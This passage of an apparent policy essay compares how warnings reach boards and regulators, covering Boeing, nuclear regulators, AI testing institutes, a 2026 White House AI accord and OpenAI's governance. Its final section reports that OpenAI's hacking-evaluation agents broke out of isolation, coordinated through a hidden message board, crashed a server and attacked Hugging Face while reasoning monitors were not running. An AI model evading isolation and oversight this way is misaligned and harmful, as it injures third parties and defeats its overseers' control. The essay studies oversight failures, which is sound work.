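Congress accepted roughly that distinction. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects. It banned interference with them and protected their right to talk to the FAA directly. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

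In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its certification unit. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but found that some remained, particularly over pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. The Act had given the FAA a say in appointments and a way to receive information directly, but had left Boeing in control of pay.

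The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one of them, it alleged, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the certification unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The member resisted and the FAA found out, so the case suggests both that the pressure continued and that the reforms worked better than the old arrangement. Later that month the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a job the agency had done itself for several years.

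### When the board hears second

In a company, internal audit's functional reporting line to the board is meant to prevent this sort of dependence on management. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, in force since January 2025, a head of audit who thinks management has accepted more risk than the company says it will tolerate must first discuss it with senior management. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the head of audit must take it to the board.

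Showing findings to managers before the board is sensible, because managers can often correct a mistake or fix a problem within days. It also lets them respond before the directors know about the problem. Suppose an auditor at an AI developer finds that a team skipped six of forty required safety tests before a release. The team's manager points out that two of the six were duplicates and promises to run the other four next quarter. The manager is right about the duplicates, so the auditor agrees to lower the rating from "high" to "medium". The board's committee reads only high-rated findings in full, so the directors get one line about this one in an appendix. The auditor has followed the procedure, but the board still doesn't know that the company released a model with four tests missing.

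Auditors may also regard someone other than the board as their real boss. Mélanie Roussy interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public service for a 2013 study and found that they acted largely as the top manager's helpers and protectors. Her interviews can't show how common this is elsewhere, but having a functional reporting line on paper didn't determine whom those auditors served.

Making the line to the board more direct may not be enough. In experiments that Carolyn Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose published in 2010, experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. Those who were to report to the board's audit committee gave lower assessments than those who were to report to management, apparently because they saw more personal danger in taking bad news to the board. This supports the concern behind Adams and Ferreira's theory that a stricter arrangement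 can reduce the flow of information, although here it was the auditors who held back. Because the company was hypothetical, the result is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how large the effect is in real companies. However, Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

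A board could ask to see the auditor's first draft, management's reply and the final rating, which would show it what changed and why. Managers would dislike this. Auditors might start to soften their first drafts, but they would have to do so before hearing management's arguments for it.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of source for an auditor: policies and organisation charts; internal reports, staff interviews and incident records; and technical material, such as test results and system logs. An auditor who sees only policies and reports misses whatever their writers left out. Technical access would address that, but it increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues also note that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a problem that an annual audit finds may already have affected three releases.

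### Going around the chain

A second channel doesn't have to be very good to be useful. In the example of the four managers, 41% of warnings got through. If a separate channel catches 30% of the warnings the managers lose, the total rises to 59%. This assumes the channel doesn't fail for the same reasons as the management chain, which is hard to arrange in practice.

Before the Columbia accident, NASA staff had ways to raise concerns outside the usual channels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they seldom used the hazard reporting system, and that managers at times disregarded calls for a safety "time out". Some engineers were so worried that they simulated a landing with blown tyres after hours. A task force had warned in 2002 that some of the reporting arrangements might make it hard for workers to stay anonymous. It proposed that an independent safety body hold one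 of three "keys" needed for a launch. Such a body could block a launch without persuading anyone else, but it would still need to know about the problem.

The evidence on whistleblowers is better than the evidence on most other channels. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly. The study includes only alleged frauds that became public, so it can't show how many employees noticed possible fraud and kept quiet.

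Internal hotlines seem to help as well. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose employees used them more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. They interpret frequent reports as a sign that staff trust the system. If that's right, a developer whose hotline receives no complaints should worry more than one that gets a complaint every week. But the companies weren't chosen at random, and those with trusted hotlines may be better managed in other ways.

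A warning can bypass the management chain, reach the board and still have no effect. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. After the first 737 MAX crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board, but Boeing kept the factory running. Investigators didn't trace the crashes to the manufacturing problems he reported, so acting on his warning might not have prevented them.

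Private sessions between an overseer and the board have been studied much less. They probably work best on a fixed timetable, such as once a quarter, so that attending one doesn't signal a problem. If a head of safety has to request a meeting without the chief executive, the request itself signals that something is wrong, and the chief executive will want to know what. Directors still have to ask about particulars, such as which recommendations management has rejected since the last meeting, because "is everything all right?" is too easy to answer with a simple yes.

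Resident inspectors can look for problems themselves instead of waiting for reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can walk around, read records and talk to staff. It limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the operator. They can still miss things. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor before workers found the damage in 2002. Inspectors on site knew of some symptoms, including clogged filters, but didn't recognise what they meant.

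Research on banks gives some support for keeping inspectors close. Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela (2021) studied what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its local offices. Banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail, compared with banks in the same areas under other supervisors. The regulator's rules and legal powers hadn't changed, so distance is the most likely explanation. Examiners could still read the figures the banks sent in, but they had fewer chances to learn what the figures left out.

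## Governments that promote an industry and police it

An inspector who works close enough to a company to spot trouble still needs a superior who wants to hear about it. In government, that superior may be a minister or president who has promised that the industry will grow. That official controls the inspector, though not the company, and strict inspections make the promise harder to keep.

Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry £100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a £30 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The rule would save an average of £150 million a year, so the country would gain from it. But a minister who expects to stay in office for two years has a 98% chance of seeing no accident without the rule and a 99% chance with it, while the £100 million cost would show up in the growth figures every year.

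A regulator with no responsibility for growth can be too strict. It gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for power stations, so it might impose the same rule even if it cost £500 million. Somebody has to weigh safety against growth, and an elected minister has a better claim to do it than a safety engineer. But if she weighs them inside her own department, outsiders may never learn what the engineers told her.

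### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. In 1954 Congress also made the AEC responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. From 1961 the licensing staff had their own director, but he answered to the same five commissioners as the people developing reactors.

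In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the AEC owned, updated the estimate in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were planning, and their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC didn't publish the update, and the public didn't see the papers until 1973. AEC officials may have believed that such an unlikely worst case would mislead people, but they also wanted the reactors built.

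Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over reactor development and weapons.

Many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar incident at another plant eighteen months earlier had not caused a meltdown, but no effective warning about it had reached the operators. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, even though Congress had changed the regulator's duties. The split did help after the accident, because the NRC had no reactor programme of its own to protect from the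 expense when it ordered costly changes at plants across the country.

### Fukushima and the economy ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2011 a power company disclosed that NISA had asked it to have local residents ask questions favourable to a nuclear project at a public meeting in 2007.

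On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. It found that TEPCO and NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that NISA knew TEPCO had done nothing to address the risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

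NISA's place in the economy ministry can't fully explain the failure of oversight. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the ministry and was supposed to double-check NISA's work. The Diet's commission found that the safety commission had told power companies they needn't plan for a long blackout, and had then asked the companies to write the justification. The Diet's commission warned that renaming institutions or replacing people wouldn't be enough.

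Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, because the owner of a reactor at Tsuruga couldn't rule out an active fault underneath it. The decision put the burden of proof on the operator, whereas NASA's managers had put it on the engineers.

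The economy ministry has since regained some influence. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for a change that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years and let the ministry decide how long they may operate. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

### Selling oil leases and inspecting rigs

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs for safety. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities.

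The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers, and its well leaked for 87 days. The national commission that investigated concluded in 2011 that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had put revenue before safety. It noted that the agency's budget was at its lowest in 1996, just as companies were expanding into deep water, where the work is more dangerous.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split the MMS into separate bureaus for leasing and safety and an office for revenue. This gave the safety bureau a director who didn't have to sell leases. But the leasing and safety bureaus both reported to the same assistant secretary, one level above their directors. The commission had wanted more, including a fixed term for the head of safety. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau still hadn't corrected long-standing weaknesses in its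 investigations and enforcement.

### Pressure on a separate regulator

None of these cases can show how many accidents separation prevented, because each government reorganised after a disaster, when it was also rewriting rules and companies were frightened. There is better evidence that separation gives a regulator's staff fewer reasons to hold back, and that a determined government can restore those reasons.

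The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been under pressure from the White House since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* made such dismissals much harder to challenge.

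The May order also called for a fast track for reactor designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of developing reactors, so the NRC would rely partly on evidence from the people promoting these designs.

Trump's order also contained a serious argument. Only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. If slow licensing keeps coal plants running, people die from the air pollution, and a regulator that counts only nuclear accidents will miss those deaths. A president may reasonably want the NRC to count both risks. But he can set a deadline without removing a commissioner who might say that a particular reactor isn't ready.

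### AI institutes inside ministries

Three government bodies that check advanced AI also belong to institutions with growth targets.

The US body opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for safety and capabilities, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The department also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI, and when it renamed the center in 2025, it added the task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

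Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract data centres. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in Britain and the sharing of technical information with the institute.

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which is also trying to build up a European AI industry. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

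| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its head | Commerce Department, with the White House involved | The science and technology department | European Commission |
| Who pays | Congress, through the Commerce budget | Parliament, through the department's budget | The EU budget, which the Commission manages |
| Who can overrule it | The commerce secretary and the president | The secretary of state | The commissioners, with the EU's courts able to review fines |
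| Can it compel anything? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission: documents, access to models, restrictions on sale, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An institute that can't compel a developer to cooperate has to please both the minister who controls its budget and the developer, which decides whether the institute can test the next model before release. If the minister also wants the developer to build a data centre, a harsh report could upset both.

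The EU's powers avoid the second problem but not the first, because the commissioners who make the final decision are also responsible for trade and industry. In September 2025 the Commission postponed an antitrust fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected, according to press reports. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Antitrust is a different area of law, but a similar objection could delay a penalty under the AI rules.

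CAISSI is in the weakest position of the three. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute has filled in since. CAISSI also stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August.

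In October a news website reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISSI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

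A White House official defended moving CAISSI closer to the president as a fix for poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Others argue that the move could bring CAISSI more prominence and money. The Rogers Commission offers some support for this view, since it wanted NASA's head of safety to report directly to the administrator. But NASA's administrator risked losing shuttles if he ignored warnings, whereas a president who has promised American dominance in AI may see a bad test result as an obstacle. Critics fear that officials will alter or play down CAISSI's findings to suit the industry.

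Publication would let outsiders judge whether that fear is justified. A minister can still overrule an institute that publishes its results, but people who have read them will see her do it. The Trump administration has also kept its rules for testing secret. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which companies share previews of powerful models with the government before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported. The administration settled the details in August but still hadn't released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A detailed account of how testers look for dangerous capabilities could help somebody misuse them, which would justify withholding particular tests but not the rules on who sees the results.

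### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House that day but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

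The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the four "layers of controls and audits" that the signatories promised. The table lists the layers and shows where each one's reporting line meets that of the people building the models.

| Layer | Its job | Where the lines meet |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them hacking into systems | The chief executive or someone below |
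| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | The chief executive or someone below, unless the board appoints and pays the team's head |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The chief executive if managers hire the auditor, the board if directors do |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure somebody fixes any problems | Whoever chooses the directors |

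The committee allows the internal team and the auditor to report their findings without going through the chief executive. In internal audit terms, the Accord provides part of a functional reporting line. It does not cover appointment, pay or removal, so a chief executive could set the team's budget and choose the auditor without breaking any promise.

The first two layers share a chief executive at all six companies, but control of the fourth layer varies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so each of these chief executives can in effect choose the directors who oversee him. Google's founders control the votes at its parent company but don't manage it day to day. Nvidia's ordinary shareholders elect its board. At OpenAI a nonprofit appoints the directors, and at Anthropic a trust can choose most of them. The word "independent" therefore means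 much more at some of these companies than at others, and the one-page text doesn't define it.

Administration officials and the six companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

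The companies are to hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for what the auditors will check. If a board has to create a new committee that first meets in late January, the committee won't have chosen the auditor, though Sarbanes-Oxley would require it to for a financial audit. A company could fix this by letting the committee confirm or replace the auditor at its first meeting.

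### Who checks whether companies comply

The board committee is supposed to review the company's compliance with the Accord. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, sits above the committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

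At the Force's first meeting, on 15 October, Clayton and Cairncross took charge of implementing the Accord. Ferguson got a committee on law enforcement, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Michael one on how companies report breaches and other incidents to the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, is to lead a study of AI's risks. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the Force was set up for 120 days. If the term began at that meeting, it ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the target date for the board committees to meet. Unless Trump extends the term or gives the job to someone else, there will be little time to review the minutes of the committees' first meetings.

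The Accord has no penalty for companies that break it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found in early October that nothing released by then gave the Force a role in enforcing it. Clayton later told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Those agencies can enforce existing law, and the FTC might be able to argue that a company deceived the public if it claimed to have had an independent audit that never took place. But a company that openly dropped the commitment would probably be safe.

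Enforcement would also depend on officials who have been asked to help the industry. Ferguson runs the agency that would bring a deception case, and he serves on a force whose declared purpose is keeping America ahead in AI. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss him at will. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own AI task force, which prosecutors are to notify, when it asks, before they open or settle AI investigations. The task force also advises on proposals to promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Such notification is a normal way to stop two offices pursuing the same company, but it also gives people whose job includes promoting AI an early chance to object to a case.

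### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. His administration's main argument is competition with China, and he says regulation would help China. Kupor said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing down at home wouldn't stop America's adversaries from advancing. He pointed to product-liability law as a reason for companies to be careful, and suggested that auditors could report to boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance. He also said officials wouldn't simply take the companies' word that they had tested their models properly.

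Companies do know their models better than any official, and a law written this year might require tests that are useless by next year. The Accord also allows its steps to be made law later. A voluntary start could show which controls work before Congress makes them compulsory.

The best evidence for self-policing comes from nuclear power, where the industry's own inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close a plant. After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and tells their chief executives how each one compares. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this peer pressure raised standards across the industry. But he also described how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory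 Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's criticism helped force out the company's top executives only after the shutdown.

The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they could build something similar. However, they have no equivalent of the NRC to back them, and they may have to be careful about what they agree to. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination among AI companies to slow development.

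Critics also object to how little the Accord specifies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that it names no common auditor and no single way to test. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a firm that had helped design the controls, and both would have kept their word. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her example is hard to rebut. Some states have begun to fill the gap with their own laws on AI audits.

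Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues more broadly that letting AI companies police their own models weakens independent checks, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*. Kupor's argument about China doesn't really answer this criticism. It is a reason not to slow the whole industry down, but it has little bearing on whether managers or directors hire the auditor, or on whether CAISSI publishes its results. Those choices would delay a company by days at most, unless the auditor found something serious.

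Liability law works better for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that injures its buyer, than for harms that victims can't trace to a particular model or damage that exceeds what the company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $3 trillion of damage can pay for at most a third of it, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the rest.

### The state as customer and developer

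Governments also buy AI, which gives them another reason to want models released. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

A government can strengthen its oversight of an industry by becoming a customer. It then suffers if a product fails, and it can use a contract to get test results, access for inspectors and the right to cancel. The US government could obtain these terms without passing a law, and the companies would find them harder to ignore than a moral obligation. But a military customer may also want capabilities that a cautious developer would hold back, and may want to keep failures secret.

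In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

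The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. But the dispute also showed other developers what they could lose by imposing a safety restriction. Emil Michael, who spoke for the Pentagon in the dispute, now leads the Force's work on how companies report breaches and other incidents. Developers may describe incidents less frankly because the person reading their reports works for a major customer.

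The same problem occurs inside the Pentagon. Under a 2023 directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before troops use them. The official in charge of research takes part in the first review, and the official in charge of buying takes part in the second. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The office that independently checks whether weapons work also reports to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut it by about half in 2025. The people who buy a weapon, use it and check it can therefore all answer to him, and nobody below him is well placed to tell him if he is wrong that the need is urgent.

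Congress can ask questions from outside this chain, and the testing office reports directly to it. But members of Congress are slower to learn of problems, and much of the evidence is classified.

Civilian departments can have the same conflict. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission, and leading AI companies agreed to take part. The department's nuclear experts also help developers test whether their models would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Few people outside the department are qualified to do that work, so moving it elsewhere could make the tests worse. The department could keep the experts and still separate their budget and reporting line from those of the officials who need the platform to succeed. But both reporting lines would still lead to the energy secretary, who has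 promised the president a working platform.

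## Safety committees, boards and trusts inside AI developers

Governments learn much of what they know about advanced AI from the companies that build it, so it matters who inside those companies hears bad news and who can act on it. More is public about OpenAI than about its competitors. Two state attorneys general negotiated part of OpenAI's structure, directors described that structure in court, and the company had a serious failure in July 2026 that outsiders can now follow almost day by day.

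### From OpenAI's testers to its directors

Caputo traced how a warning moved through OpenAI in 2024. The Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. The group decided which cases to send to the company's leadership and the board, and could recommend precautions. Leadership then decided what to do, and the board could overrule its decision.

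Caputo's main worry was the advisory group. The chief executive appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from dismissal. If the testers reported a danger and the group disagreed, it could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

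Little of this had changed by September 2026. OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities was still the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Under it, leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so a member who wants a second term has to keep leadership's confidence. The chief executive or his designee makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decisions.

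OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. It refers readers to the older policy for details of who approves a release. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to the new framework, and material changes go to the committee "for oversight", which isn't the same as needing its approval.

The advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but that several promises appear only in the old one. They include commitments to halt development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability and to make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI said in August that it would update the old framework.

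Staff who distrust this route can instead use OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which lets them take a safety concern to the Compliance team, anonymously if they like, or to a regulator without telling the company first. Compliance consults experts, then decides whether the right people have already dealt with the matter or it should go to senior leadership, the advisory group or the committee. The policy bans retaliation and is an improvement on having only a manager to tell. But it doesn't assure employees that a concern will reach the committee, because a company department makes that choice.

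### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's safety committee has become more separate from management. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

OpenAI was by then planning to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Because the nonprofit's assets belonged to a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop the plan. They let it go ahead in return for 20 concessions. These are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and in a statement announced the next day in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI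 recapitalization* (2025).

Several of the concessions concern oversight:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that this right is "non-exclusive", so somebody else can remove them too.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' profits.
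- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require precautions, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and within a year at least one other director had to do the same.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

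Both may be right, since the agreements gave the committee strong formal authority, while Weissman was asking whether anyone would use it. The main reason for doubt is that the two boards overlap. By autumn 2026, nine of the foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. To replace a company director, the other two would need four of those nine to vote with them for a majority.

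The mission-only rule is also hard for those nine people to follow. They may weigh investors' returns when they approve a budget but must disregard them when they discuss a safety decision, and many decisions involve both cost and safety. If engineers wanted to suspend a training run for three weeks to install better monitoring, the directors could treat this as a safety matter or as a question of cost. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security" or the contract that gives the committee its power of approval.

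Some directors also do business with the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Another advocacy site, *OpenAI Report Card*, highlights a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when Altman left it. Cerebras benefits if OpenAI trains more models sooner, though owning part of a supplier doesn't make anyone approve an unsafe model. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California to reopen the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

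### Two delays and no visible staff

The best evidence that the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

This looks like what Aghion and Tirole suggested for an uninformed board, withholding approval until management produces evidence. It also counts against Weissman's view, at least for product releases. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Delaying a flagship model by two months would show much more independence than delaying a minor update by two days, and the absence of pushback is less impressive if the requests were easy to meet.

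Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own in September 2026. When asked in the Musk trial whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Given the question, the remark may mean less than critics think.

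The agreement on resources is secret, so the company may be lending the committee staff without disclosing it. But staff on loan would return to managers whose work they had reviewed, much like the Boeing engineers who acted for the aviation regulator while Boeing set their pay. The foundation could afford to hire its own reviewers. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and twenty reviewers at $1 million each would cost at most 2% of that.

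On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director with no seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum and suggests it was partly a public relations move after a summer of bad news. Christiano is nevertheless unusually well qualified. He once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and later headed AI safety at the US government's testing institute. A director who can interpret test results himself depends less on management's summary, though he still has to know which results to ask for.

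### The Hugging Face breach

The events of summer 2026 are a harder test of this structure than any product release. OpenAI was using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to measure how well unreleased models could hack. Each agent should have been isolated from the others and from the internet, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

The table combines dates from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and from Not For Private Gain, which draws on press reports and OpenAI's disclosures.

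| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents started using an improvised message board | A team noticed agents communicating that month but didn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Incident responders linked it to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board |
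| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations, and agents soon found another way to communicate | Undisclosed who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly | OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI moved to contain the agents | Staff concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
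| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The company's leadership knew by this date at the latest |

Ten weeks passed between the first messages and OpenAI's discovery, and staff had at least two good opportunities to stop. One was the advice of 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Another came on 7 July, when the company resumed the same kind of test three days after agents had crashed a server. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that odd behaviour had become familiar, as falling foam did at NASA.

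This is easier to see afterwards. A company running thousands of agents gets many alerts, and it would finish very little if it halted everything for each one. The responders may have made a reasonable judgement with the information they had, but part of the trouble was that they had so little. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

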